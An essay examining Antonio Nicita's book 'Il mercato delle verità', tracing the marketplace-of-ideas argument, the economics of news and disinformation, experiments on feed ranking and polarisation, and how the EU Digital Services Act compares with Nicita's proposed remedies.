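# Antonio Nicita's "Il mercato delle verità": disinformation, platforms and democracy

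## The book, its author and the idea it argues against

*Il mercato delle verità* ("The Market for Truths") is a 2021 book by the Italian economist Antonio Nicita about disinformation, online platforms and democracy. According to the publisher's summary, its central claim is that having many sources of information can lead people away from the truth. Defenders of free speech often picture public debate as an open market in which competition between opinions produces knowledge. Nicita holds that today's market instead trades in "plausible facts" according to demand, and that algorithms that select content from personal data and past choices make polarisation worse. He concludes that democracy needs new rules.

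The Bologna publisher Il Mulino published Nicita's *Il mercato delle verità* in October 2021 as a 240-page paperback in its "Contemporanea" series. A month later, Francesca Scaringella (2021) described it in *Inchiostri*, the book column of the magazine *Formiche*, as a search for rules that could reconcile freedom of expression with a well-functioning democracy. The Italian subtitle, *Come la disinformazione minaccia la democrazia*, means "How disinformation threatens democracy". Il Mulino's English page instead uses "misinformation", which usually has a different meaning.

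Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive or manipulate. Misinformation is false content that people pass on without meaning to deceive. A vaccine scare is disinformation when a campaigner invents and spreads it, and misinformation when a worried parent believes it and forwards it. Some people use the terms differently. At a meeting in Lugano in November 2022, where Nicita spoke about his book, the doctoral student Andrea Frattolillo used misinformation for any spreading of fake news and disinformation for the part that aims to deceive and manipulate public opinion, as the Università della Svizzera italiana reported in *Social media and misinformation* (2022). He added that freedom of opinion legally protects people who spread fake news, even though what they spread limits other people's right to information.

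### The author

Nicita is a professor of economic policy at LUMSA University in Rome and has spent much of his career working on regulation. On 14 November 2013, the Chamber of Deputies elected him with 297 votes to the board of the Autorità per le garanzie nelle comunicazioni (AGCOM), the Italian regulator for telecommunications, broadcasting, newspapers and post. When he took office on 9 January 2014, AGCOM (2014) said that he taught economic policy at La Sapienza in Rome and had worked for fifteen years on competition and regulation, above all in electronic communications. His term ended in October 2020, according to the International Institute of Communications' profile *Antonio Nicita (Prof)*.

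The regulator, AGCOM, was already examining disinformation in those years. Its inquiry into online platforms and the information system produced an interim report in 2018, titled *News vs. fake in the information system*. Manganelli and Nicita list the report in the references of their later book on digital markets.

*Il mercato delle verità* came out a year after Nicita left AGCOM and a year before he entered politics. At the time he sat on the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the European Commission's impact assessments. He has been a senator since September 2022, according to PwC's profile *Antonio Nicita*, and belongs to the centre-left Democratic Party. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Social media, bill to ban algorithm addiction* describes a bill he has put forward with his party colleague Lorenzo Basso. It would prohibit, under specific conditions, what the two senators call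 algorithmic dependency and algorithmic influence, and would make the top managers of large platforms and AI systems more accountable.

### The five chapters

The table of contents begins with recent events, followed by psychology, political philosophy and media pluralism. The market for truths has its own chapter only at the end.

Chapter one, "The years of disinformation", draws heavily on examples from the United States. One section covers "alternative facts", the phrase Donald Trump's adviser Kellyanne Conway used to defend a false account of the crowd at his 2017 inauguration. Another, on how to build a false story, uses the example of the "birthers", who falsely claimed that Barack Obama was born outside the country and so could not be president. The next section, "Murder the media", takes its title from words that rioters scratched on a door of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. It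 is followed by "Pennsylvania Avenue", named after the street between the Capitol and the White House. The chapter then turns to false science and the pandemic, and closes with a section titled "From fake news to disinformation". In its summary of the book, Il Mulino also singles out Covid-19 and the disputed presidential election as occasions for disinformation on a global scale.

The second chapter, "Manipulations, distortions, polarisations", is about minds and groups. Its sections distinguish lying to others from lying to oneself, and instinct from reason. They also cover cognitive biases and informational cascades, in which people set aside what they know and copy the judgement of those who went before, and they end with partisanship and extremism. The third chapter, "Freedom and truth", goes back to two Greek ideals of speech, *parrhesia* (speaking frankly) and *isegoria* (the equal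 right to speak in the assembly). It then discusses fallibility and legitimacy, and its final section is on the metaphor of the marketplace of ideas.

In chapter four, Nicita continues with that metaphor and discusses pluralism, the presence of many independent voices in the media, first as fairness and then as competition. He then takes up information as an economic good, the failures of the marketplace of ideas, and its digital form. The fifth chapter, "The market for truths: paradoxes and remedies", has sections on a paradox that Nicita takes from the economist Ronald Coase, the harm disinformation does to democracy, and what he calls the right "(not)" to be "(dis)informed". The chapter's last heading is a question about which rules a market for truths needs.

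### The marketplace of ideas

The marketplace of ideas is the view that open competition between opinions lets the truth prevail, so the state should not restrict speech. In *Mercato delle idee e fake news*, the philosopher of law Francesco Biondo (2023) explains the comparison. Someone spends scarce resources, such as time, money or reputation, to bring a thesis before the public, much as a seller brings a product to market. People "buy" the thesis when they accept it as true, and rival theses then lose support. False theses, like bad products, fail to find buyers. Each new thesis also forces people who hold older views to improve their arguments. On this view, the law doesn't need a censor to check ideas in advance, and a censor would do harm because he might suppress a thesis that later evidence would have supported.

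Biondo follows the argument from the poet John Milton through John Stuart Mill to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. Milton wrote before anyone had a theory of markets. In June 1643 the English Parliament ordered that no book or pamphlet be printed until an official had approved and licensed it, and in 1644 Milton urged Parliament to reconsider in *Areopagitica*. Solomon, in *History Speaks*, and many others quote its rhetorical question about Truth and Falsehood: "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" Milton also had practical objections. He wrote, in a passage that the University of Central Arkansas reprints in *The Areopagitica*, that a licenser's commission obliges him to pass only what most people already accept. He also thought that the rigour of their inquisitions had made Italy and Spain no better or wiser.

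Dobranski points out in *Principle and Politics*, however, that Milton wanted Parliament to reconsider one licensing order and did not oppose all censorship. The American free-speech organisation FIRE notes that he attacked control before publication but had little objection to suppression afterwards. He excluded Catholic writings from the freedom he defended because he feared they would help restore Catholicism and its censors, and he worked as a licenser himself during the revolution. Biondo concedes that the market metaphor fits Milton loosely, since people in a market also act for gain and Milton's confidence in truth rested partly on his faith in God.

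In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued without theology that even false opinions are worth hearing. If the authorities silence a true opinion, people lose the chance to exchange error for truth, and if they silence a false one, people lose something almost as valuable, the clearer and livelier sense of the truth that comes from "its collision with error". Mill also rejected the defence that the authorities silence only what is certainly false, because anyone who calls a proposition certain while forbidding others to deny it is judging without hearing the other side. He thought a person's judgement deserves trust only when that person has listened to everything others could say against it and has learned from whatever was just.

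That last condition is demanding, and Mill knew how often people fail to meet it. He observed that those who lack confidence in their own judgement rely on "the world" in general, which for each of them means the part they come into contact with: their party, sect, church or class. Biondo reads this as an early remark on how reassuring it is to think in groups. Mill's observation also brings him closer to Nicita than the usual story of the marketplace of ideas suggests.

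The economic language dates from the 1919 US Supreme Court case *Abrams v. United States*. Five defendants had been convicted under the Espionage Act of conspiring, in wartime, to publish leaflets that, among other things, called for a general strike. The Court upheld the convictions. Holmes, who had accepted limits on wartime speech only months earlier, dissented, and Justice Louis Brandeis joined him. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Abrams v. United States*, Holmes saw no immediate danger in the "silly" leaflets of an "unknown man" and argued that the defendants had meant to help Russia, not Germany.

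Holmes begins by conceding that persecuting opinions is perfectly logical for anyone who has no doubt of his premises or his power and badly wants a particular result. But people have fought for many beliefs that were later overturned, and those who realize this may conclude that "free trade in ideas" is a surer way to get what they want. On this view, the best test of truth is whether a thought can win acceptance "in the competition of the market". Holmes called the American constitution an experiment, and he allowed the state to restrict speech only when it threatens to interfere so immediately with the law's pressing purposes that the country's safety requires a check.

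The phrase "marketplace of ideas" does not appear in Holmes's dissent, but it is so closely associated with it that Teaching American History's introduction to *Abrams v. United States* praises his eloquent use of the metaphor. Biondo points this out in a footnote, citing the legal scholar Vincent Blasi, whose reading of Holmes matters more than the wording. On that reading, Holmes, a philosophical pragmatist who admired Darwin, did not expect debate to produce the one correct answer, least of all about values. He valued free speech because over time it generates new ways of thinking and discredits obsolete ones.

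In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) the US Supreme Court gave online content the same protection as print and described the internet as a "new marketplace of ideas". The Court presumed that, without evidence to the contrary, rules on what people may say would probably hamper open debate more than they helped it. Biondo remarks that few Europeans would share that optimism today. Some European jurists reject the metaphor because their legal tradition balances freedom of expression against other rights.

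### The assumption Nicita attacks

In Lugano, Nicita called for the metaphor to be abandoned. He argued that it assumes "information consumers" are rational and autonomous, and so judge information independently and on its merits. Cognitive research has shown that human rationality is limited, and in his account platforms amplify these limits by profiling users (inferring their traits and preferences from their data and past behaviour) and offering them content that matches. He therefore wants media regulation to centre on a right not to be disinformed, rather than on the right to information alone, as it used to.

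Nicita's argument does most damage to the popular version of the marketplace, in which truth wins because people recognise it. If people pick the facts that suit them, a thought's power to get itself accepted measures its appeal, and an appealing falsehood can pass Holmes's test. The argument is less effective against Mill, who describes how people come to deserve trust in their judgement but does not promise that they will make the effort. A defender of Mill could accept everything Nicita says about biased audiences and reply that they need more exposure to opposing views. Nicita would then have to answer that the platforms' selection now hinders that exposure, a claim about the platforms' behaviour that can be tested with evidence.

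Biondo shows that the market metaphor can be defended without assuming that audiences are rational. He calls the idea of a perfectly competent, sovereign consumer untenable, and says he takes no position on whether audiences can select content rationally. He argues that the market can keep convictions evolving even if supply and demand never balance. He finds the comparison useful partly because economists already know how markets fail.

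The search for truth is also only one of the reasons people give for free expression. Biondo lists three more: the autonomy of the speaker, the participation of citizens in democratic government, and distrust of public censors. Evidence that audiences reason badly does not weaken the argument from autonomy. It may even strengthen the distrust of censors, since officials have the same biases as everyone else and their own interests in what the public believes. But Biondo notes that people who defend free speech for the sake of participation can accept, and may even require, rules that give political parties equal space in the media, because citizens need an equal chance to take part.

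## The economic argument: why more sources can lead people away from the facts

Nicita's reply to a defender of Mill begins with the limits of attention. Milton worried about readers who couldn't get hold of a book because a licenser disliked it. Someone with a phone can now open thousands of sources but doesn't have time to read most of them. Nicita said in Lugano that the problem today is less access to information than its selection, according to the account by the Università della Svizzera italiana. His slides for the Italian think tank Astrid, *Pluralismo e democrazia nella società digitale*, list information overload and cognitive bias among the pitfalls of the marketplace of ideas, and place the algorithm between "matching" and pluralism.

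Nicita argues that people can't weigh all the information available to them and are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and believe what fits their existing views. Platforms profile them and rank content to match their preferences. Suppliers then offer them plausible facts that suit those preferences, which turns the marketplace of ideas into a market for truths. This creates information bubbles, which give people an illusion of knowledge. For example, someone who has read ten articles that agree with each other feels well informed. Nicita regards these bubbles as especially open to manipulation. This makes sense because a campaigner who knows what a group already believes can better judge which lies it will accept.

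The steps about limited rationality, profiling and bubbles come from the Lugano account. The trade in plausible facts comes from Il Mulino's summary of Nicita's book, which adds that distorted and emotional information increasingly looks more credible than plain facts. Both sources describe the mechanism but give no data to support it.

### Why news is an awkward thing to sell

Economists wrote about information as an economic good long before Nicita's book. Their usual reasoning explains why a market for news can end in market failure, where free exchange leaves society worse off than it could be.

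A news story is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy. AGCOM's 2018 technical report *Le strategie di disinformazione online e la filiera dei contenuti fake*, which dates from Nicita's time on the regulator's board, attributes the fixed cost mainly to the newsroom and finds it heaviest for publishers of original, high-quality reporting. Rivals can repeat that reporting within minutes without paying for the work. Digital distribution has also made it cheap to enter the business, and the faster news cycle leaves less time for checking.

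Readers also have trouble judging the quality of news. People can judge bread by eating it, but reading that a bank is in trouble doesn't show them whether the reporter called a second source. This makes it hard for careful publishers to charge more.

False beliefs also harm other people, an effect economists call an externality. A person who votes because of a false story bears little of the harm, since one vote rarely decides an election, but everyone else has to live with the government that many such votes produce. Similarly, someone who skips a vaccine because of a false story may infect a neighbour. Individual readers therefore have little reason to check a claim they enjoy, even if society would be much better off if they all did.

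Here is an invented example, not taken from the book. A platform has 1,000 users, and each click on a story earns its publisher 1 cent of advertising. A checked report costs €2 to produce and 15% of users click on it, so it earns €1.50 and loses €0.50. A story that confirms users' existing views costs €0.10 to produce and 25% click on it, so it earns €2.50, for a profit of €2.40. If the platform ranks stories by clicks, it puts the second one first.

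The ranking then widens the difference. If the checked report slips down the feed and only 500 people see it, it gets 75 clicks and loses €1.25. At these click rates it needs about 1,334 viewers to break even, while the confirming story needs 40, so losing reach does far more damage to the publisher with the high fixed cost. This can happen even if nobody wants to deceive anyone and the confirming story is true. It makes checking hard to finance, but it leads to disinformation only if someone also finds that making things up is the cheapest way to confirm what people think.

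### The business of false stories, as AGCOM saw it in 2018

AGCOM's economists described false content as a supply chain with four stages: people create a message, turn it into an article, image or video, distribute it, and get value from it, in money or otherwise. In the first stage, the creators profile their target audience, look for divisive topics that are already circulating, and build the message around what the audience believes. This closely resembles Nicita's idea of plausible facts made to order, although AGCOM was describing organised deception and he is describing the market as a whole.

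Besides money, AGCOM listed political and ideological aims, the wish for status in an online community, and satire or play as motives. It found that a single campaign often had both economic and political motives.

The commercial version depended on how companies buy advertising. In automated trading, software auctions the space on a page while the page loads, and advertisers bid for a type of person more than for a place in a particular publication. They often don't know which sites will carry their advertisements. A fabricated story can therefore earn as much as a checked one if it's opened by someone advertisers want to reach. Advertisers could block lists of sites, but AGCOM judged that such measures didn't work well against people who knew the system. It also cited an estimate by the research firm Warc that intermediaries kept 60% of the money and publishers received 40%, which makes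 an expensive newsroom even harder to fund.

AGCOM's main example was Veles, a Macedonian town of about 55,000 people. CNN reported in 2017 that people there ran at least 100 political websites publishing false stories in favour of Donald Trump. Many were students, some of them minors. They gave their sites names like those of American news outlets, bought fake Facebook accounts to share and comment on the stories, and signed up for Google's advertising service, which cost nothing. Some had help from writers in the United States, who could make a story fit what American conservatives expected.

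One of them told CNN that he had earned €2,000 to €2,500 a day during the campaign, in a country where the average worker made no more than €400 a month. An NBC report, which AGCOM also cites, gave earnings of about $5,000 a month. Over a full month, the first figure is more than ten times the second, and AGCOM warned that no reliable data on such earnings existed.

AGCOM wrote that this kind of business became much less sustainable after Google and Facebook changed their advertising rules and ranking systems, though it expected producers to adapt. Veles is good evidence for Nicita's argument about incentives, because teenagers with no stake in American politics wrote what one group of Americans wanted to read. It doesn't show how much of people's news was false. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) points to growing evidence that people encounter misleading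 or untrustworthy content on platforms relatively rarely.

### When competition increases slant

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, showed that whether competition improves news depends on what readers want. Most economists had expected it to improve news as it improves cars. In their example, unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", quotes a gloomy economist and leaves out the earlier rate. Another runs "Turnaround in Sight", quotes an optimistic strategist and leaves out the current level. Neither prints anything false, but each selects facts so that its story leans one way, which Mullainathan and Shleifer call slant.

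In their model a newspaper receives a figure *d*, and a reader expects *b*. The paper prints *n*, and its slant is the difference between *n* and *d*. Readers dislike slant, with a weight *c*, and they dislike news that contradicts them, with a weight *k*. (Both dislikes grow with the square of the distance.) If all readers expect the same thing, a paper with no rivals does best by printing

*n* = (*k* × *b* + *c* × *d*) / (*k* + *c*)

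which is an average of what readers believe and what the data show. If *k* is zero, readers only want information and the paper prints *d*. Competition from a second paper drives the price down to zero and leaves the slant exactly where it was.

When readers disagree, competition can move newspapers further from the facts. If readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, *c* and *k* both equal 1, and the data come in at 0, a single paper that serves everyone prints 0. Two competing papers aim at −1.5 and 1.5, beyond their own most extreme readers, and print −0.75 and 0.75. They move apart because similar papers compete for the same readers by cutting prices, while distance lets both charge more.

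That last result doesn't carry over easily to a social media feed, where most content is free and sources have no price war to escape. Mullainathan and Shleifer remark that one owner with two newspapers would cater to both sides but would have no reason to make either paper more extreme than its most extreme readers. A platform that ranks thousands of free sources looks more like that owner than like two rival papers. So the model gives good support to the idea that a market will supply news that fits what people already think, but much weaker support to the idea that platforms push people toward more extreme views.

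In the model, a "conscientious reader" who buys both papers can put together the facts that each left out, and ends up better informed than with one paper or with two that lean the same way. More sources lead people away from the facts only if each person uses a few that agree. Nicita's point about selection matters most here, because a feed that matches a person's preferences is less likely to show them the other paper. But reading both sides only corrects for omission. Newspapers in the model never invent evidence, and if they did, a reader couldn't recover the facts by combining two invented stories.

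There is no public sign that Nicita relies on this model. It doesn't appear in the publisher's summary, the table of contents, the Lugano account or the Astrid slides. The nearest link is a footnote in AGCOM's 2018 report, which cites Mullainathan and Shleifer for the point that outlets with extreme views can now enter the market more easily and win a niche audience.

More recent theory studies outlets that earn money from engagement. *Competition and Cognition in the Market for Online News* (2025) models online publishers that exploit how polarised readers perceive bias. In this model, higher search costs can reduce the echo-chamber effect, which fits Nicita's worry that easy choice is part of the problem. Neutral outlets may also benefit when polarisation is lopsided, so catering to one camp isn't always the most profitable strategy.

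### Does ranking polarise people?

According to Il Mulino's summary, automatic selection makes polarisation worse, and researchers have tested this on real users. They usually measure affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party and its supporters) by asking people to rate how warmly they feel towards each side from 0 to 100.

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, switched a sample of consenting users from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The users also saw more untrustworthy content on both platforms. This is awkward for Nicita because it means that ranking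 reduced people's exposure to such content, at least on Facebook and Instagram in 2020.

A companion experiment by Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the bubbles more directly by reducing what people saw from sources that shared their politics. This didn't reduce polarisation either. According to the summary of *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, a Niskanen Center podcast with Guess, some conservative Facebook users are in a bubble, but the algorithm may not be to blame for polarisation.

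I would be a mistake to stop there, because switching an algorithm off is a different test from switching it on.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran both tests in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Users who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one didn't change their views, just as in the Meta study. Those who moved the other way became 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations more conservative about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine. A shift of 0.12 would move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th.

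The likely explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. If so, the null results from Facebook and Instagram don't rule out an effect of the algorithm, since those users had already been exposed to it for years. But the effect comes from the 1,206 participants who had been using the chronological feed, and people who choose that feed may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said in PsyPost's article *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* that the effects are small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks.

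X's ranking also only partly fits Nicita's description. As he would expect, it showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did and posts from political activists 27% more often. But conservative material made up a larger share of the political posts Democrats saw, too, at 9.3% instead of 5.4%, which wouldn't happen if the system only matched people's preferences. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other party, although opinions moved.

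Researchers have changed that dislike by changing which posts people see. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to others' for a week. People who saw fewer felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The uncertainty is large (the first effect could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees), but both results suggest that seeing more of these posts increases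 dislike.

So ranking can affect hostility. Piccardi and colleagues found less support for Nicita on the separate question of whether commercial ranking favours hostile posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Reducing the hostile posts also had no significant effect on how much people used X.

The longest of these experiments lasted six months, around the 2024 US election. Stray and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 people to either their normal feeds or one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some of the alternatives favoured posts likely to appeal across party lines, and one added stories from credible news outlets. Taken together, the alternatives lowered affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards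 the other by 1.5 points. The change was very small, though the browser extension that reordered the feeds only worked on desktop computers and couldn't alter what other people posted.

The effect on business was mixed. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. In my worked example, the story that confirms people's views always wins, but on X a less divisive feed held people's attention slightly better than the company's own feed.

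The news ranking comes closest to Nicita's main concern, which is facts. It lowered polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, but participants reported worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers don't know why. Possibly people don't much want the reporting that a healthy market would supply, as Nicita's argument assumes. Six months of extra stories from credible outlets also had no detectable effect on what participants knew about the news compared with the control group, which is a bigger difficulty for anyone who hopes to fix the problem through the feed alone. Nicita's slides also stress that disinformation travels through mainstream media too, which no experiment on social media feeds can measure.

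## The rules the book proposes and how European law compares

The experiments give Nicita modest evidence that ranking can shift opinions and hostility, but even much stronger evidence wouldn't settle whether the state should act on it. Many people who would regulate a polluting factory want the state to leave speech alone, even if the results are bad. Nicita's last chapter has a section on the economist Ronald Coase, who found this combination of views strange.

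### Coase's paradox

*The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas* (Coase, 1974) compares what people assume about the two markets. With goods, they assume that consumers choose badly, that producers won't serve the public interest unless forced to, and that the government is competent and well-meaning enough to intervene. With ideas, they assume that consumers choose well, that producers can be trusted, and that officials are inefficient and have bad motives.

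Coase put this down to self-interest and self-esteem. Intellectuals make their living in the market for ideas, so they think highly of it and prefer regulation for other markets. His best evidence was the press. American newspapers that insisted on their own freedom hardly ever objected when the government regulated what radio and television stations broadcast. British newspapers supported the BBC's monopoly, and Coase thought this was mainly because commercial stations would have competed for their advertising. For years the BBC couldn't broadcast news before 7 p.m.

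But people can have selfish reasons for a belief that is true. Coase's more important claim is that the markets for goods and ideas don't differ fundamentally. Economists call for intervention when there are externalities, and someone who spreads a harmful idea almost never compensates the people it harms. They also call for it when consumers know too little, and Coase doubted that the public was better at judging economic policies than at choosing food. Fraud is a third reason to intervene, and he thought newspapers and political speeches contained plenty of it. Yet he expected people to dismiss out of hand a "Federal Press Commission" modelled on the agency that polices misleading advertisements. By the usual criteria, he wrote, the case for intervention is "much stronger" for ideas than it generally is for goods. He wanted decisions about regulation to be made the same way in both markets,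 even if the resulting laws differed.

This argument can support regulating goods less, if the government is as incompetent as people assume when the subject is ideas, or regulating ideas more, if it is as capable as they assume when the subject is goods. Coase also allowed for a government somewhere in between, which ought to regulate goods less and might regulate ideas more, and he left the choice to his colleagues.

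The Objective's *Law and censorship in social media* (2022) applies Coase's reasoning both to platforms that ignore the harm their algorithms do to public opinion and to the European Union's attempt to regulate them. In FEE's *The Economist Whose Theory Predicted Today’s Calls for Censorship in the 1970s* (2022), Peter Jacobsen uses the same reasoning against regulation. He argues that journalists and academics defended free speech while they dominated the market for ideas, and have less reason to now that podcasters and YouTubers have taken their audience. Coase remarked that many intellectuals picture themselves as the ones doing the regulating. A critic could say this of Nicita, a professor and former commissioner, but it wouldn't show whether his rules would work.

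Neither the publisher's summary nor the account of the Lugano talk includes Nicita's own conclusion about the paradox, but his call for new rules puts him among those who favour more regulation of ideas.

In *Relaunching Coase's Paradox in the Age of Social Networks and Covid-19 Pandemic*, Marchetti (2022) applies the paradox to platforms, treating misleading posts about the US election and the pandemic as pollution of public debate. He argues that platforms are becoming accountable for polluting content that their users share. The comparison helps in deciding who should answer for the harm, because an authority can supervise a few platforms much more easily than millions of users. It helps less with measuring the harm. An inspector can measure smoke without taking a view on politics, but someone has to judge a post false or misleading before calling it pollution, and officials sometimes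 get that wrong.

### A right not to be disinformed

Nicita avoids part of this difficulty by proposing to regulate how posts reach people. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which Pica (2025) quotes, already gives Europeans a right to receive information and ideas without interference by public authorities. That right helps a reader whose government blocks a newspaper. A right not to be disinformed would also give her a claim about what a platform selects for her.

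In Lugano, Nicita gave three examples of how to secure this right: transparency of information flows, control of profiling, and more power for users. The account by the Università della Svizzera italiana doesn't specify who would have to provide these, but only platforms can provide most of them. So a right that began as protection against the state would become one that the state enforces against companies.

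Italian constitutional law may offer some support. In *Il diritto ad essere informati*, Cianci (2023) starts from Article 48 of the constitution, which guarantees a free vote, and argues that constraint should not be defined narrowly. She considers digital channels particularly well suited to steering voters before an election. On this reasoning, the right would protect the freedom of the vote as well as people's interests as readers.

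A rule on how platforms select posts for users doesn't stop anyone from saying something false. Someone could still post that a vaccine is deadly, and the rule would cover whether the platform pushes the post to people it has profiled as likely to believe it. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana reports that Nicita has also rejected official labels on news.

Selection and opinion are harder to separate than this suggests, though. A rule that makes a platform disclose its ranking criteria is neutral about content, but one that makes it show fewer falsehoods requires someone to identify them first. Nicita's slides for Astrid end with Hannah Arendt's warning that freedom of opinion becomes a farce if nobody guarantees factual information. Supervising the feed can't provide that guarantee without some judgement about facts.

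A citizen would struggle to enforce such a right. Suppose a voter in Bari sues a platform because it showed her forty false stories about a candidate. She would have to prove that the stories were false, that the platform's ranking brought them to her rather than her friends or her own searches, and that they harmed her. Proving that the stories were false may be easy, but the other two are very hard to prove. Even the experiment on X, with its thousands of users, measured only an average shift, which doesn't show what happened to one person. Much of the harm also falls on other voters, who may never have seen the stories.

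In this broad form, then, the right works better as a principle for regulators than as a ground for lawsuits. A narrower version could work in court, because whether a platform offers a feed without profiling, for instance, has a yes-or-no answer. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, sets out the duties of online platforms in the EU, but Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the case law hasn't yet clarified whether individuals can sue a platform for breaching the regulation or must leave enforcement to the authorities.

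### Nicita's remedies and the Digital Services Act

The European Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, ten months before Nicita's book came out, so the similarities between them aren't evidence that he influenced the law. The DSA places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month, or 45 million people. The Commission supervises these services itself and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. According to Peers, the Commission's list of them includes services run by Meta, X, Google and TikTok, and since August 2026 also Reddit and ChatGPT.

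**Transparency** wouldn't by itself change which posts people see. At most, a user who wonders why her feed is full of stories about migrants could learn that it's because she watched two similar videos to the end. Article 27 of the DSA, as reprinted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including the most important criteria. But platforms do this in their terms and conditions, which few people read and which only describe how the system works in general.

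Article 40 probably does more for Nicita's aim. It gives vetted researchers access to data from the largest platforms, and Verfassungsblog (2023) expects their findings to serve as a check on the companies' own risk assessments and audits. Researchers who study feeds from outside miss a great deal. But access to data doesn't let vetted researchers change the ranking, so they would still need experiments to establish the ranking's effects.

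The Commission has gone furthest in enforcing transparency. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, over the platform's paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed corrective measures on 15 July 2026.

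**Control of profiling** would change the feed itself. Without profiling, a platform might show everyone the same feed, with the newest posts first or whatever is popular in the country. According to Prighter, Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems, but users have to find and choose it. A stronger proposal from the drafting stage, described in *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* (2021), would have let platforms personalise feeds only for people who asked for it, but it failed.

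The choice of default matters a lot if people are as inattentive as Nicita thinks. At the Lugano meeting, the doctoral student Marta Taroni recommended nudging, which means making one option easier without forbidding the others. She suggested steering users to accept only some cookies, so that the algorithm gets less of their data. A feed that starts without profiling would also be a nudge, and a much stronger one than a setting in a menu.

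A chronological feed might not give people more accurate information, since users in the Meta experiment saw more untrustworthy content on it. Article 38 therefore protects users' freedom to choose more clearly than it protects them from false content.

The DSA's limits on advertising may matter more here. According to the European Parliament's summary, platforms may not target advertisements by profiling people on sensitive data, which under EU law includes political opinions and religion. This makes it harder for a campaigner to pay to reach people who are ready to believe him. The ban doesn't apply to posts that the ranking system spreads for free.

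**More power for users** means people can tell a platform what they want and the platform acts on it. The DSA bans interfaces that mislead or manipulate users, and Article 27 requires platforms with several ranking options to let people switch between them at any time. The Commission's case against TikTok shows how little such controls can achieve. On 6 November 2026, the Commission reached the preliminary view that the "For You" feed breaks the DSA by drawing people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. In its view, tapping "not interested" stops working after a while and refreshing the feed helps only briefly.

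The Commission's case against TikTok comes closer to Nicita's idea than anything else it has done. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials deliberately examined videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules. They attributed the harm to repetition and didn't ask TikTok to remove anything. They want it to recommend videos based on what users say they want instead of signals such as how long someone watches. Officials believe no regulator had challenged an engagement-based feed in this way before. TikTok can still contest the findings.

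Nicita now wants something similar in Italy. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that when he and Lorenzo Basso presented their bill on algorithmic influence, they said the rules should put people at the centre rather than the time they spend on a platform.

User control that works for videos about dieting may not work for politics. Someone caught in a stream of sad videos may well want to get out, and a working button would help her. But someone with confirmation bias may want more of what she already believes, and she can use full control of her feed to build the bubble that Nicita worries about. His own account of how people choose facts is the best reason to doubt this remedy, at least on its own.

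### Who draws the line

Nicita's undated Astrid slides set out four views of content moderation, in which a platform removes or restricts what users post:

- Platforms shouldn't moderate at all, because that is censorship.
- Moderation is acceptable, and the issue is how a company's terms of service relate to "toxic" content.
- Moderation is acceptable, but companies shouldn't regulate themselves.
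- The argument about moderation misses the real subject, which is the relation between free speech and power. (The slide alludes to the proverb about looking at the finger instead of the moon.)

The slides move "towards (co)regulation" without arguing for any one of these views. In co-regulation, companies apply rules under duties that a public authority sets and supervises. Nicita leaves several matters open, including audits and inspections, the line between harmful and illegal content, and whether an algorithm will save us. He also warns that regulation could be counterproductive if it goes beyond the terms of service. The slides reproduce the American law that protects platforms when they remove material in good faith and doesn't treat them as the publisher of users' posts. That approach is very different from Marchetti's accountable platforms.

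European lawmakers have answered some of these questions. Under Article 34 of the DSA, the largest platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including their algorithms, and under Article 35 they must reduce them. Independent auditors check the platforms' compliance each year under Article 37. The systemic risks include both illegal content and "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". A lawful falsehood can therefore count as part of a risk even though nobody has a duty to delete it.

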